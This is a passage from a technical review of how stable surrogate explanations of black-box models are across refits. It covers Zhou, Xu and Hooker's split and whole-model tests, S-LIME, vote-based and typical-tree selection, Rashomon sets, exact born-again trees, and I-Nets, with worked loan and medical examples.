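At the cap, the algorithm makes the leading split whatever its estimated risk, so the limit α no longer applies. With σ at 0.2, α at 10% and a cap of 500,000, this happens when the observed gap is smaller than about 0.0005. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker report that the algorithm often reached the cap on the depression data. They suggest that 88 questions, each with several possible thresholds, offer too many splits of nearly equal quality, and that an analyst could choose a shorter list of candidates in advance. The most common tree still appeared in 86% of refits, so a node that reaches the cap is not necessarily unstable.

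The cap matters more for continuous features. In the earlier example, where the probability of default rises steadily with a debt score between 0 and 1, 1,000 training applicants would put candidate thresholds about 0.001 apart. With 500,000 inputs and soft labels, 95% of refits place the best threshold within about 0.009 of 0.5. That range contains about 17 candidates, so the algorithm would reach the cap without identifying the best one, even though the choice of feature would be clear. Testing only one threshold per feature, or a coarser grid of thresholds, would avoid using most of the inputs to resolve differences that few readers care about.

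Zhou, Xu and Hooker later ran a comparison with a lower sample cap of 100,000, again with random forests. The most common three-level approximation tree appeared in only 14% of refits on breast-cancer data. A published tree should therefore mark the nodes where the sample reached the cap and give the estimated risk at each.

### Dependence on the input generator

The test estimates what would happen with a new pseudo-sample from the same generator. With a different generator, another split may be best, or the same split may be easier to identify.

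The perturbation alone can make a split easier to reproduce by making the generated inputs less like the real ones. In the eight experiments, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker moved each categorical value to a neighbouring category with probability 1/7. If an analyst does this to missed payments and card debt in the loan data, the two features agree for only 65% of the generated applicants, compared with 80% of the real ones. The true gap in gain then rises from 0.002 to 0.0028, and the number of inputs needed falls from 54,000 to about 33,000.

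Lower in the tree, the generator depends on very few real cases. The training data for the published depression tree had 836 patients, but only 28 of them reach one of its lowest nodes. The algorithm can generate half a million inputs there, but all are perturbed copies of those 28 patients' answers, which also supply the candidate thresholds. A refit that keeps the same 28 patients may well repeat the split, but the test doesn't measure the risk that a new group of patients would change both the inputs and the candidate thresholds.

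In the journal version, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker examined how the generator responds to changes in the data. They simulated two classification problems and drew a new sample of 1,000 cases for each of 100 fits. Approximation trees fitted to perturbed copies of the samples varied much less in structure than ordinary CART trees fitted to the teacher's outputs on the samples themselves. The approximation trees also had higher fidelity, but they were fitted to far more inputs and used the split test, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the perturbation.

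The analyst still has to choose the width of the perturbation. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker suggest basing it on where future predictions will be needed, or setting it by cross-validation. Refitting the tree with a narrower and a wider perturbation would show which splits depend on that choice.

### Neural-network teachers

The split test uses only the teacher's outputs, so it can be used unchanged when the teacher is a neural network. The forest-based rule for when to stop growing the tree needs an estimate of how much the teacher's predictions would vary with new training data, so it can't be used unchanged.

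The journal version of Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's paper includes one experiment with a neural network, which had a single hidden layer of five units and classified breast-cancer samples. They refitted the tree 100 times with caps of 5,000 and 50,000 inputs per node and compared the top four layers. The approximation trees had fewer distinct structures than the baseline. The higher cap improved stability, but Zhou, Zhou and Hooker note that a satisfactory result may need even larger samples. The baseline was slightly more stable than it had been with a forest, which they attribute to the task being simple enough for the network to give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

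Results from such a small network on an easy problem are limited evidence about larger networks. Thresholds may also be harder to stabilise with networks than with forests. A forest's output changes in steps, at thresholds taken from the training data, and the approximation tree takes its candidates from the same data. Some candidates therefore fall exactly where the forest's output jumps, and a jump is easy to locate. A network's output usually changes smoothly, unless the network is so confident that its output resembles a step at the class boundary.

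The strongest evidence from neural networks concerns a different kind of surrogate, LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) applied the same test to LIME. LIME generates inputs around the case being explained, labels them with the teacher and fits a linear model with only a few features. It adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with the remaining errors. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would beat the runner-up again in a new sample. If this is uncertain, it draws more inputs and starts again. Because the correlation is an average, the central limit theorem applies without the extra step that Gini impurity requires.

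One of their teachers was a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 24 hours of hospital records. Each hour had 25 measurements, so the network had 600 input features. They explained the predictions for each of 50 patients 20 times and compared the selected features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either.

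| Features selected | Average Jaccard index, LIME | Average Jaccard index, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

Ordinary LIME ranked the same feature first in only about half of all pairs of explanations, while S-LIME always did. As with the trees, much of the difference comes from sample size, since LIME used 1,000 inputs and S-LIME could use up to 100,000. For a small network with two hidden layers trained on breast-cancer data, S-LIME with a cap of only 10,000 inputs raised the index for the first feature from 0.73 to 1.00, but raised the index for the top three features only from 0.71 to 0.74.

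These results show that the test can stabilise a sequence of choices when the teacher is a neural network. A five-level tree is harder because it can involve 31 choices rather than five, and most of them apply to only part of the data. At 500,000 inputs per node, it could require 15.5 million network evaluations. That takes little compute for a small network on tabular data, but if the teacher is a large model billed per query, the cost may force the analyst to accept a lower cap or a shallower tree.

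## Choosing among whole trees, rule lists and formulas

The split test relies on a greedy tree program making one choice at a time. Programs that search for rule lists or formulas often make random changes to a complete candidate and keep the ones that help, so there is no fixed sequence of choices to test. Zhou, Xu and Hooker therefore compare finished surrogates. Their method uses only the teacher's outputs and would work with a neural network, but all their experiments used a random forest as the teacher.

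### Comparing finished surrogates

The analyst sets a size limit, such as three levels for a tree, and generates many candidates within it. The program groups candidates that have the same structure, even if their thresholds differ. It then draws a fresh pseudo-sample and calculates each candidate's loss, the average mismatch with the teacher. The candidate with the lowest loss in each group represents that group, and the best representative is the provisional winner.

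Next, the program applies the approximation tree's test to whole surrogates. It adds up each other representative's estimated chance of beating the winner in a new pseudo-sample. If the total is below α, the winner becomes the surrogate. Otherwise the program generates new candidates, draws a larger pseudo-sample and tests again, until the total falls below α or the sample reaches its maximum size.

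The loss is a simple average over inputs, so the test doesn't need the delta method. The experiments used hard labels and cross-entropy, so the loss on an input is −log q, where q is the probability the surrogate gives to the teacher's class. If a leaf gives a class a probability of exactly zero, a single input that the teacher assigns to that class would make the loss infinite, so the program has to keep leaf probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

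For the loan network, comparing whole trees takes fewer inputs than comparing first splits. With soft labels and squared error as the loss, the two-level tree that starts with missed payments has an average loss of 0.0154, and the one that starts with card debt has 0.0164. Their difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.028 across applicants, so the rule requires about 4,400 inputs for a 5% risk, compared with 54,000 for choosing between the two root splits. Most of the noise at the root comes from income, which neither root split uses. Both finished trees also split on income, which removes most of the noise. Two closer rivals start with income, then split on missed payments on one side and card debt on the other. Including them raises the requirement to about 13,000 inputs.

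The test can't distinguish between surrogates that make identical predictions. A tree that starts with income and then splits on missed payments on both sides computes the same function as the tree that starts with missed payments, so their losses are equal in every pseudo-sample. Zhou, Xu and Hooker merge equivalent formulas before the test, but not equivalent trees.

### Where the candidates come from

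To get candidate trees, the program draws 100 synthetic data sets and fits an ordinary greedy tree to each.

The rule lists are falling rule lists, a type that Wang and Rudin introduced in *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) for doctors who need to treat the patients at highest risk first. The estimated risk never rises from one rule to the next, as in this example from the mammography data:

```
IF ill-defined margin AND age 60 or over   THEN risk of malignancy is 90%
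ELSE IF irregular shape                    THEN 82%
ELSE IF spiculated (spiky) margin          THEN 45%
ELSE                                       6%
```

Wang and Rudin first use a data-mining program to collect conditions that apply to enough cases. Their model gives people who match no rule baseline odds of a positive outcome and multiplies the odds by at least 1 at each step up the list, so the risk never rises from one rule to the next going down. A random search changes the list by swapping two rules or by replacing, adding or removing one. The sampling version of this search visits lists in proportion to their probability, given the data and a stated preference about length, and every list it visits can serve as a candidate.

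The search often gets stuck among similar lists, so Zhou, Xu and Hooker run it on ten synthetic data sets and pool the 1,000 lists from each run.

Symbolic regression starts with a population of random formulas, then repeatedly alters and combines them and keeps the ones that predict best. The 10,000 formulas in the last generation are the candidates. A computer-algebra package groups equivalent formulas, such as x + 1 and x + 2 − 1, ignoring the values of coefficients. The experiments allowed only addition and multiplication, because more operators would have required too much computation.

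### Results with random-forest teachers

The experiments used 961 mammography records, with every feature converted to yes or no, and 569 breast-cancer samples with 30 numerical measurements. For each data set, Zhou, Xu and Hooker trained one forest, kept it fixed and fitted each kind of surrogate 100 times with the test and 100 times without it. They set α to 5% and limited trees and formulas to depth three and lists to three rules. Each fit started with 1,000 inputs. The number could grow to 100,000 with the test but stayed at 1,000 without it.

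| Data set | Surrogate | Commonest structure without the test | Commonest structure with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | Falling rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammography | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Falling rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% |

The most common structure sometimes differed with and without the test. For the mammography rule lists, the most common list without the test appeared 21% of the time, but only 1% of the time with it. A list with the same three rules in a different order rose from 19% to 94%. An analyst who fitted many lists to 1,000 inputs each and kept the most frequent could easily have chosen the wrong one.

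As with approximation trees, much of the improvement may come from the larger samples rather than from the test. Without the test, the most common and third most common mammography trees differ only in whether the tumour's shape or its margin comes first, so neither is preferable on loss. Yet all 100 refits with the test put shape first, probably because the program fits its candidate trees to larger data sets as the sample grows, and the greedy algorithm then settles on one order by itself.

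The published shares support this. With 1,000 inputs, the four most common trees differ in two choices, and in each case the less common option appears in less than a third of them. If a choice goes the other way in a third of fits with 1,000 inputs, then under the normal approximation it does so in fewer than one in 100,000 fits with 100,000 inputs. A single greedy tree fitted to 100,000 inputs without any test would therefore probably have been about as stable.

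An approximation tree would also have used fewer inputs. If each of the 100 candidates gets its own data set of the current size, one round at the cap uses 10 million inputs, while a three-level approximation tree with the same cap per node uses at most 700,000. The case for comparing whole surrogates is stronger for rule lists and formulas, because a random search can return different surrogates even from the same large data set.

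### Why deeper trees defeat the test

When Zhou, Xu and Hooker raised the maximum depth to seven on the breast-cancer data, the test no longer seemed to add stability. They explain that the candidates all matched the forest about equally well, so telling them apart would have taken an infeasible number of inputs. When they varied depth and cap together, a higher cap generally lowered the entropy of the resulting structures, but deeper trees needed a higher cap to reach the same entropy.

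A full three-level tree has seven splits, so with 30 features there are 30⁷, or about 22 billion, possible structures. A full seven-level tree has 127 splits, and the number of possible structures has 188 digits. Most of them would match the forest badly, but so many would match it well that 100 candidates may all have different structures, and the next refit may produce 100 others. Deep trees are also less likely to recur exactly. If each of the 127 splits independently had a 99% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only 28% of the time.

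Their theorem relates the difficulty to the number of candidates, N, and the smallest gap between any two of them. For each pair, the gap is the true difference in average loss divided by the standard deviation of that difference across inputs. Let η\* be the smallest gap in absolute value. If the loss differences are normal and η\* is large compared with √(ln N / n), the theorem puts the chance that the test asks for more inputs at no more than

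N × √((8/π) ln(N/(2α))) × e^(−nη\*²/2).

As in the sample-size rule, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required n, while adding candidates raises it only with the logarithm of N. According to the theorem, deeper trees are therefore difficult mainly because their best candidates are close together.

The printed bound is too small, however. The test requires a lead of √2 z standard errors, where z is the normal quantile for a risk of α/(N − 1). The proof starts with the exponent −(√n η\* − √2 z)²/2 and drops √2 z as negligible. But squaring the bracket multiplies √2 z by √n η\*, so the effect of dropping it grows with the sample size. With two candidates, a gap of 0.01, α at 5% and 250,000 inputs, the bound gives 0.002%, while the exact chance under the same assumptions is 0.4%. Keeping the term corrects the bound and does not change the conclusion about gaps and candidates.

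The theorem also counts gaps between candidates that aren't the best, although only the gaps between the best candidate and its rivals affect the result. In the loan example, the two trees that use missed payments on one side and card debt on the other have the same true loss. This makes η\* zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the test still works because neither tree is the best.

A second part of the theorem limits how large the next sample can be. With 100 candidates and 1,000 inputs so far, the limit is about 1.9 billion, which is too loose to help an analyst plan.

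### Comparison with approximation trees and S-LIME

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also ran approximation trees and S-LIME 100 times on each data set, again with α at 5% and a cap of 100,000. S-LIME's structure was the ordered list of the five features it selected to explain a prediction.

| Method | Commonest structure, mammography | Commonest structure, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole trees | 100% | 94% |
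| Approximation tree | 80% | 14% |
| S-LIME | 55% | 93% |

They suggest that the two older methods are less stable because each choice depends on earlier ones, which makes the total risk harder to control. But many of the differences between trees are only in the order of the splits. On the mammography data, the approximation trees had two structures, which appeared in 80% and 20% of refits. One splits on shape and then margin, the other on margin and then shape, and both split last on whether the patient is 60 or over. Every refit therefore divided the patients in the same way.

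The shares also understate S-LIME's consistency. It selected the same first three features in every mammography refit and the same five, ignoring order, in 81%. On the breast-cancer data, it selected the same five in every refit. Zhou, Hooker and Wang found a similar pattern when they tested S-LIME on a forest trained on the breast-cancer data, with a cap of 10,000. The first four features were the same in all 20 explanations of one prediction, but the fifth varied between two features with almost equal local effects.

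S-LIME was also tested on a known mathematical function of five features, at a point where the two features in each of two pairs had nearly equal slopes. With 1,000 inputs, ordinary LIME ranked the features within each pair inconsistently, while S-LIME ranked them consistently. These results concern explanations of single predictions, so they can't show which method gives the more stable description of a whole model.

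The 14% for approximation trees on breast cancer needs more explanation, because Zhou, Zhou and Hooker had reported 69% for the same data in 2018. The settings differed in several ways:

| Setting | 2018 experiment (69%) | Later comparison (14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on inputs per node | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Levels of splits | 5 | 3 |
| Trees count as the same if they share | Features and thresholds | Features |
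| α | 10% | 5% |
| Noise added to numerical features | Variance about 1/50 of the feature's range | Bandwidth of 2 |
| Forest | 200 trees | scikit-learn's default settings |

The shallower trees, looser definition and stricter α should all have made the later trees more stable, but the lower cap should have made them less stable. A rival split that wins in 5% of fits with 500,000 inputs wins in 23% with 100,000.

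The input generator may matter even more. On standardised features, noise with a bandwidth of 2 is twice the standard deviation of the data. In the original units, it would be far larger than the measure of concave points, whose values are all below 0.3, but would barely change area, which runs into the thousands. Either way, many of the inputs are unlike any real sample, which changes which splits are best and how close the competing splits are. Because all the settings changed at once, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of each setting.

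The refits also agree more than the 14% indicates. The four most common approximation trees, which make up 43% of refits, have the same first three splits and differ only at the lowest level. All four start with worst perimeter, a measure of the largest cell nuclei in the sample. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker compared whole trees, 94% of refits started with worst radius instead, and the other 6% with worst perimeter. Radius and perimeter carry almost the same information, so this looks like another near tie. Two auditors using different methods could each report a reproducible first split but disagree on the feature.

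### Candidates that never enter the comparison

The test estimates the risk only among the candidates in its pool. Suppose the best structure appears in 1% of greedy fits. A pool of 100 candidates then lacks it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and those refits have to choose another structure. Two refits would disagree roughly 46% of the time, even if the test reported a risk below 5% in both. If the structure appears in 5% of fits, the pool lacks it only 0.6% of the time.

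Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that too few candidates made the results less stable, and that the number needed depends on the search. Ten candidates were nearly enough for trees, but formulas needed at least 10,000 because the search for them can easily get stuck.

A larger pool doesn't help if the search never generates the right kind of candidate. For example, comparing greedy trees can't solve the checkerboard problem, but an analyst could add trees from an optimal search to the pool. For rule lists, *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) derives a lower bound on the objective that holds for every falling rule list beginning with given rules. If that bound is worse than the objective of the best list found so far, the search can rule out all those lists without generating them.

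### Independent inputs make the choice easier

Most of the experiments generated inputs by adding noise to real rows, which keeps some of the correlation between features. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also tried drawing each feature independently. Three-level trees became more stable, while deeper trees were about as stable as before or slightly less so. They explain that independent sampling covers more of the input space, making candidates easier to tell apart, but that the differences may lie in feature combinations that are unlikely in practice.

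Independent sampling can also change which surrogate the analyst selects. For the real loan applicants, missed payments make the best first split. If the analyst draws the three features independently, income has a gain of 0.072 and missed payments only 0.048. A stable root then requires about 400 inputs instead of 54,000, but that root is income. The tree is easy to reproduce because it describes the network on a population in which missed payments and card debt are unrelated.

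Zhou, Hooker and Wang describe a related problem with permutation importance. Shuffling a feature's values forces the model to extrapolate, which can give highly misleading results. An analyst who chooses a surrogate using inputs with independently sampled features can compare the leading candidates again on inputs that preserve the correlations. If the ranking changes, the first ranking depended on how the inputs were generated.

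## Other ways to obtain one stable tree

### Fixing the seed

The easiest way to get the same tree twice is to fix the random seed. The program then generates the same synthetic inputs and breaks ties in the same way on every run, so a colleague can reproduce a published tree exactly. But the tree is just as arbitrary as before, because it depends on which seed was chosen. For the loan network with missed payments, card debt and income as features, using 1,000 inputs, about 62% of seeds give a tree that starts with missed payments, and 38% give one that starts with card debt.

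It also lets the analyst choose a preferred tree. An analyst who wants card debt at the root can try five seeds, with about a 90% chance that at least one puts it there. To guard against this, the analyst can pick the seed before looking at any tree and report how often other seeds give the same structure.

### Sampling separately at every node

Larger pseudo-samples reduce the variation if the extra inputs reach the nodes that need them. Breiman and Shang's born-again trees method (1996) fits a single tree to synthetic data labeled by a tree ensemble. To get more inputs for a deep node, it uses rejection sampling, which generates inputs from the whole population and discards those that fail the conditions on the path, so the extra inputs can fail to reach that node.

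This leaves deep nodes short of data. Suppose a path leads to patients who have a diagnosis found in 2% of people and who take a drug prescribed to 10% of people with that diagnosis. Only 0.2% of generated inputs satisfy both conditions, so about four of 2,000 draws reach the node, or about 40 of 20,000.

Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste by generating only inputs that belong at the node. Their mixture of bell curves makes this possible because the features are independent within each component of the mixture. The conditions on a path limit each feature to a range, from sᵢ to tᵢ, so the share of component j that satisfies all of them is a simple product. The program gives the component the weight

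wⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where wⱼ is its share of the whole mixture, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that component, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It picks a component in proportion to these weights, then draws each feature from a bell curve cut off at the ends of its range. Every draw satisfies the path. The price is a cruder generator, because correlations between features can come only from the mixing of components.

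The comparison of the two methods used a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, with the same mixture for both. The table gives the average share of matching nodes among ten trees from each method.

| Inputs | Born-again trees | Node-by-node sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of inputs used to choose each split. This is probably right, but only if the splits were very uneven. In a balanced tree with 31 nodes, the size they used in a user study, 20,000 inputs would leave 2,500 at each of the lowest splits, which is more than the 2,000 per node with which their own method reached 0.52. Splits on rare diagnoses would be uneven enough to explain the difference.

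Even with 20,000 inputs at each node, a third of the nodes differed. Some of this difference may come from the order in which the tree grows. The algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain next and stops at a set size, so when two leaves have nearly equal gains, either could get the last split. A tree of fixed depth doesn't have this kind of near tie.

Their theorem compares the extracted tree with the exact greedy tree, which the same algorithm would build from unlimited inputs. For any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size at which the two trees make the same prediction for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not guarantee that they have the same structure, and the exact greedy tree may itself match the teacher poorly.

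The proof assumes that every node has a single best split, so the features chosen for the splits should also stop changing once the sample is large enough. But the theorem gives no formula for that sample size.

The method works with any teacher, and Bastani and colleagues also tried it on neural networks for five data sets. Their trees matched the networks better than CART trees did on all five, though often by a small margin. They measured stability only with the forest as the teacher.

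### Voting on each split

Lu and Lee's distillation decision tree chooses each split by repeated sampling. At each node, the program draws a fresh pseudo-sample from the region the node covers, fits a one-split tree, and records the feature and threshold. It does this about 100 times, keeps the most common result, and moves on to the children.

The records also give what Lu and Lee call two-level stability. The first level is how often each feature is chosen at a node, and the second is how its thresholds are distributed when it is chosen. An analyst can use these to tell whether a node has a near tie between features or a clear feature with an uncertain threshold.

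On the loan network, voting works well but uses inputs less efficiently than fitting one tree to all of them, because a vote loses information by counting a narrow win the same as a wide one. If each of the 100 small trees is fitted to 1,000 inputs, about 38 of them start with card debt on average, and a majority do in only about 0.5% of runs. A single tree fitted to all 100,000 inputs would start with card debt in about 0.1% of fits.

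Nearly duplicate features can also divide the vote. If tumour radius and tumour perimeter each win 30 votes and texture wins 40, the program would split on texture, even though radius and perimeter would each beat texture in about 60% of samples.

Averaging the thresholds of trees fitted to separate samples can give a more accurate threshold than fitting one tree to the pooled samples. In the example where the probability of default rises steadily with a debt score, 95% of thresholds fall within 0.07 of the best one when each tree is fitted to 1,000 inputs. Pooling 100 such samples reduces the error only by a factor of the cube root of 100, to about ±0.015. Averaging 100 separate thresholds reduces it by a factor of the square root of 100, to ±0.007. The average keeps any bias that all 100 thresholds share, but the symmetry of this example rules out such bias.

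Lu and Lee use the mode instead of the average, partly because outliers affect it less. The mode also works better when the thresholds fall into two groups. For the function x², the two best thresholds are −0.71 and 0.71, but their average is 0, where a split is useless. When there is only one group, however, the mode is less precise than the average. The peak of a smoothed curve through 100 thresholds has roughly three times the spread of their average, or about ±0.02 for the debt score. A sensible compromise is to average the thresholds in the largest group.

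Their main test of stability used a function of two features. They trained a random forest on 50 observations and fitted an interpretable tree with nine splits. Eight of the splits used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97% of them. The thresholds also fell within narrow ranges.

These figures are high, but the test was fairly easy, since choosing between two features at random would already give 50%. Each figure is also conditional on the splits above the node, so it doesn't measure how often a second run would reproduce the whole tree. The figures describe single repetitions, though, and a vote among 100 of them is more reliable. If 97% of repetitions favour a feature, another vote at the same node will almost certainly favour it too.

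Each node takes a million teacher queries at 10,000 inputs per repetition, so Lu and Lee vote only on the splits that someone will read. Below those splits, an ordinary program grows large subtrees so that the whole tree still predicts well. Lu and Lee also suggest growing only the branch that interests the analyst and processing separate branches in parallel.

The readable part of the tree may contribute little to its fit. For Boston house prices, the readable splits accounted for 74.5% of the tree's total improvement in fit when the teacher was a random forest, but only 26.3% when it was a support vector machine. With the support vector machine, most of the improvement came from subtrees whose structure nobody had tried to stabilise.

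That tree also had two branches with no real houses. The program drew inputs uniformly over the range of the data, so it could find a reproducible split in a region where no house exists. Lu and Lee therefore recommend reporting the share of real observations at each node. They also warn that one tree for the whole model may be an inefficient way to explain a very large neural network.

### Choosing the most typical tree

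An analyst can also fit several complete trees and keep the one whose predictions agree most often, on average, with those of the others. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool that applies this method to any trained model and its training data. Its purpose is to check whether models that analyse network traffic rely on shortcuts or spurious correlations, which an unrepresentative tree could hide.

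In the loan example, suppose that 62 of 100 candidate trees start with missed payments and 38 start with card debt, and that the two kinds of tree agree on 80% of applicants. A missed-payment tree has a mean agreement of about 0.92 (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.8), compared with 0.88 for a card-debt tree, so the tool would select a missed-payment tree.

The majority is less reliable when there are fewer candidates. With ten trees, the selected tree starts with card debt about 22% of the time, because trees that start with it are sometimes in the majority. The table compares this with the other procedures on the same network.

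| Procedure | Total inputs at the root | Chance that card debt is the root |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 1,000 | 38% |
| Most typical of 10 trees | 10,000 | 22% |
| One tree | 10,000 | 16% |
| Vote among 100 one-split trees | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| One tree | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Pooling the inputs is better than selecting a typical tree if the program is greedy and can handle the larger sample. Selecting a typical tree makes more sense for programs that search at random.

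Selection by agreement also handles near duplicates better than voting does. Trees that split on radius and trees that split on perimeter make nearly the same predictions, so their agreement favors both over a tree that splits on texture. But the choice between radius and perimeter is still nearly random, as is the choice between two trees that apply the same tests in a different order. Jacobs and colleagues want the tree's decision rules to be insensitive to the sample, yet their selection step compares only the trees' predictions.

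To find a stable tree, Bertsimas and Digalakis fit one collection of trees to part of the data and a second collection to all of it. For each tree in the second collection, they calculate the average path distance, a measure of structural difference, from the trees in the first. They then choose among the trees with the best trade-offs between distance and accuracy. Across six health-care applications, they report an average improvement of 38% in stability for a 4.6% loss of predictive power. These trees were not fitted to a teacher model. For a surrogate, fidelity would replace accuracy, and both collections could be fitted to fresh pseudo-samples.

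Either kind of selection needs a minimum fidelity, or it may favour very small trees merely because they resemble one another.

### Listing every good tree

Choosing one tree hides the fact that others were nearly as good. An analyst can instead list all trees whose scores are within a chosen tolerance of the best, called the Rashomon set. Vidal and Ferry review several recent programs for this. One by Arslan and colleagues (2025) produces trees in order from best to worst, so the analyst can stop once there are enough. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues (2026), is orders of magnitude faster than a complete search. It finds only part of the set, but a larger part than earlier approximate methods.

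These programs learn from labelled data and were not designed to fit surrogates. But Vidal and Ferry point out that programs for optimal trees can fit surrogates if the teacher's outputs replace the true labels. The same substitution should work for these programs.

The list of near-best trees can be much more stable than the single best tree. For the loan network, six two-level trees have total gains between 0.173 and 0.175, and the next best has 0.162. With a tolerance of 0.008, a pseudo-sample of 1,000 inputs would nearly always produce the same six trees, but identifying the best of the six takes about 13,000 inputs.

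Together, the six trees also support firmer conclusions than any one of them does alone. All six use income, four use missed payments and four use card debt. An auditor can conclude that a good two-level description of this network needs income, and that missed payments and card debt can largely replace each other. Someone who needs a single tree for a report can pick one from the list using a rule fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order of the features. The choice is still arbitrary, but openly so, and it will not change with the seed as long as the list stays the same.

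This depends on a clear gap in the scores. If many trees score close to the tolerance, each new sample will move some of them on or off the list. That is likely with deeper trees, and their lists can also become too long to read.

### Converting a forest exactly

A random forest can be converted into a single tree without synthetic inputs. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest tree with the same prediction as the forest for every possible input. The term "born-again" comes from Breiman and Shang, whose method only approximates the forest.

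The method relies on the fact that a forest contains a finite number of thresholds. Together, these thresholds divide the input space into rectangular cells, and the forest predicts one class throughout each cell. The algorithm then works out the smallest depth that a tree needs for any region R made of such cells:

- depth(R) = 0 if every cell in R has the same class;
- otherwise, depth(R) is the minimum, over all splits of R, of 1 + max(depth(left), depth(right)).

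The algorithm stores each answer for reuse and skips splits that cannot improve on the best one found so far. Other versions minimise the number of leaves, or minimise depth first and then the number of leaves. All versions completely remove surrogate-fitting variance because they use no pseudo-sample.

The resulting trees are usually too large to read. Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on six data sets, using forests of only ten trees with at most three levels each. The forests averaged 51 leaves, while the equivalent single trees averaged 567 when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. On breast-cancer data, the minimum-depth trees averaged 2,279 leaves.

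Many of those leaves cover inputs that never occur. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training case on one side, the minimum-depth trees shrank from an average of 567 leaves to 33, and accuracy barely changed. But the smaller tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest everywhere, and its structure depends on which cases are in the training data.

The problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Minimising leaves on the breast-cancer forests took 23 minutes on average. A faster version samples 1,000 cells in each region, makes the split with the highest gain, and uses a solver to check that each final region has only one class. Its trees still match the forest exactly, but they average about 20% more leaves than the optimum. Because the cells are sampled at random, two runs can return trees that differ in structure but compute the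 same function.

Even the smallest tree is generally not unique. In an example from one of the proofs, a forest predicts class 0 only if all d features are at or below zero. A tree has to check every feature but can do so in any order, so with five features there are 120 smallest trees. The same is true of the loan network's hard labels, which predict default for anyone with at least two of the three risk factors. Twelve different trees with three levels and six leaves reproduce these labels, four for each choice of first feature.

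To choose among such trees, the algorithm checks the features in the data set's column order and takes the first split that achieves the minimum. The same forest therefore always gives the same tree, but rearranging the columns can change the root. The choice is arbitrary in the same way as fixing a seed, except that all the possible trees make identical predictions.

The method doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because a network has no finite list of thresholds. If a network predicts default whenever one score exceeds another, its boundary is a diagonal line, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate it with a staircase. Adding splits makes the steps smaller, but the match is never exact. Vidal and colleagues conclude that exact surrogates are typically unattainable for neural networks.

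An exception is a network whose features can take only a few values. Eight queries describe the loan network completely, and the same recursion would then find its smallest tree. With 20 yes-or-no features, about a million queries would be enough. Ten numerical features with ten bins each give ten billion cells, and the network's output may still vary within a cell.

Vidal and Ferry describe two recent methods that preserve a forest's predictions exactly, but only on some inputs. The method by Yajima and Matsui (2026) does this for plausible inputs, and the one by Akkerman and colleagues (2026) for plausible inputs on which the forest is also confident. Both produce a smaller ensemble rather than a single tree. The conversion algorithm can similarly work on only the regions that contain data.

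### Predicting a tree from the network's weights

Interpretation Nets (I-Nets) are designed for neural-network teachers and avoid sampling in a different way. An I-Net is a second neural network that takes the teacher's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues developed the tree version in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (2024) for cases where privacy rules keep the training data from the person who needs the explanation.

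An I-Net is trained on the weights of many networks, each fitted to a different artificial data set. It learns to turn each set of weights into a tree that matches the corresponding network on that network's data. For every node, it outputs a score and a threshold for each feature, and the tree splits on the feature with the highest score. Once trained, the I-Net produces a tree for a new network without querying it.

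The researchers compared I-Nets with ordinary CART surrogates on networks trained on eight real data sets. The CART surrogates had to use 10,000 synthetic inputs drawn without knowledge of the training data. They repeated each fit ten times and measured fidelity on real test cases.

| Method | Mean fidelity | Standard deviation across ten trials, by data set |
|---|---|---|
| I-Net | 86.2% | 0 on all eight |
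| CART, varied distributions | 73.2% | 6.7 to 27.8 points |
| CART, uniform inputs | 72.8% | 0.05 to 15.6 points |
| CART, normal inputs | 59.7% | 0 to 33.8 points |

In the trials with uniform inputs, only the sampled points changed between trials, so those figures are direct evidence that surrogates of neural networks can vary a great deal between refits. On one of the breast-cancer data sets, fidelity had a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. Two trees whose fidelity differs by that much must classify at least 15.6% of the test cases differently. The rows for varied distributions are less informative about refits, because each trial also used a new input distribution.

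Marton and colleagues report that using more than 10,000 synthetic inputs did not improve fidelity, because the inputs came from the wrong population. In a case study on credit-card defaults, a CART surrogate matched the network on 82.7% of the synthetic inputs but on only 25.3% of real clients. A procedure that stabilised this tree would have produced the same misleading explanation each time.

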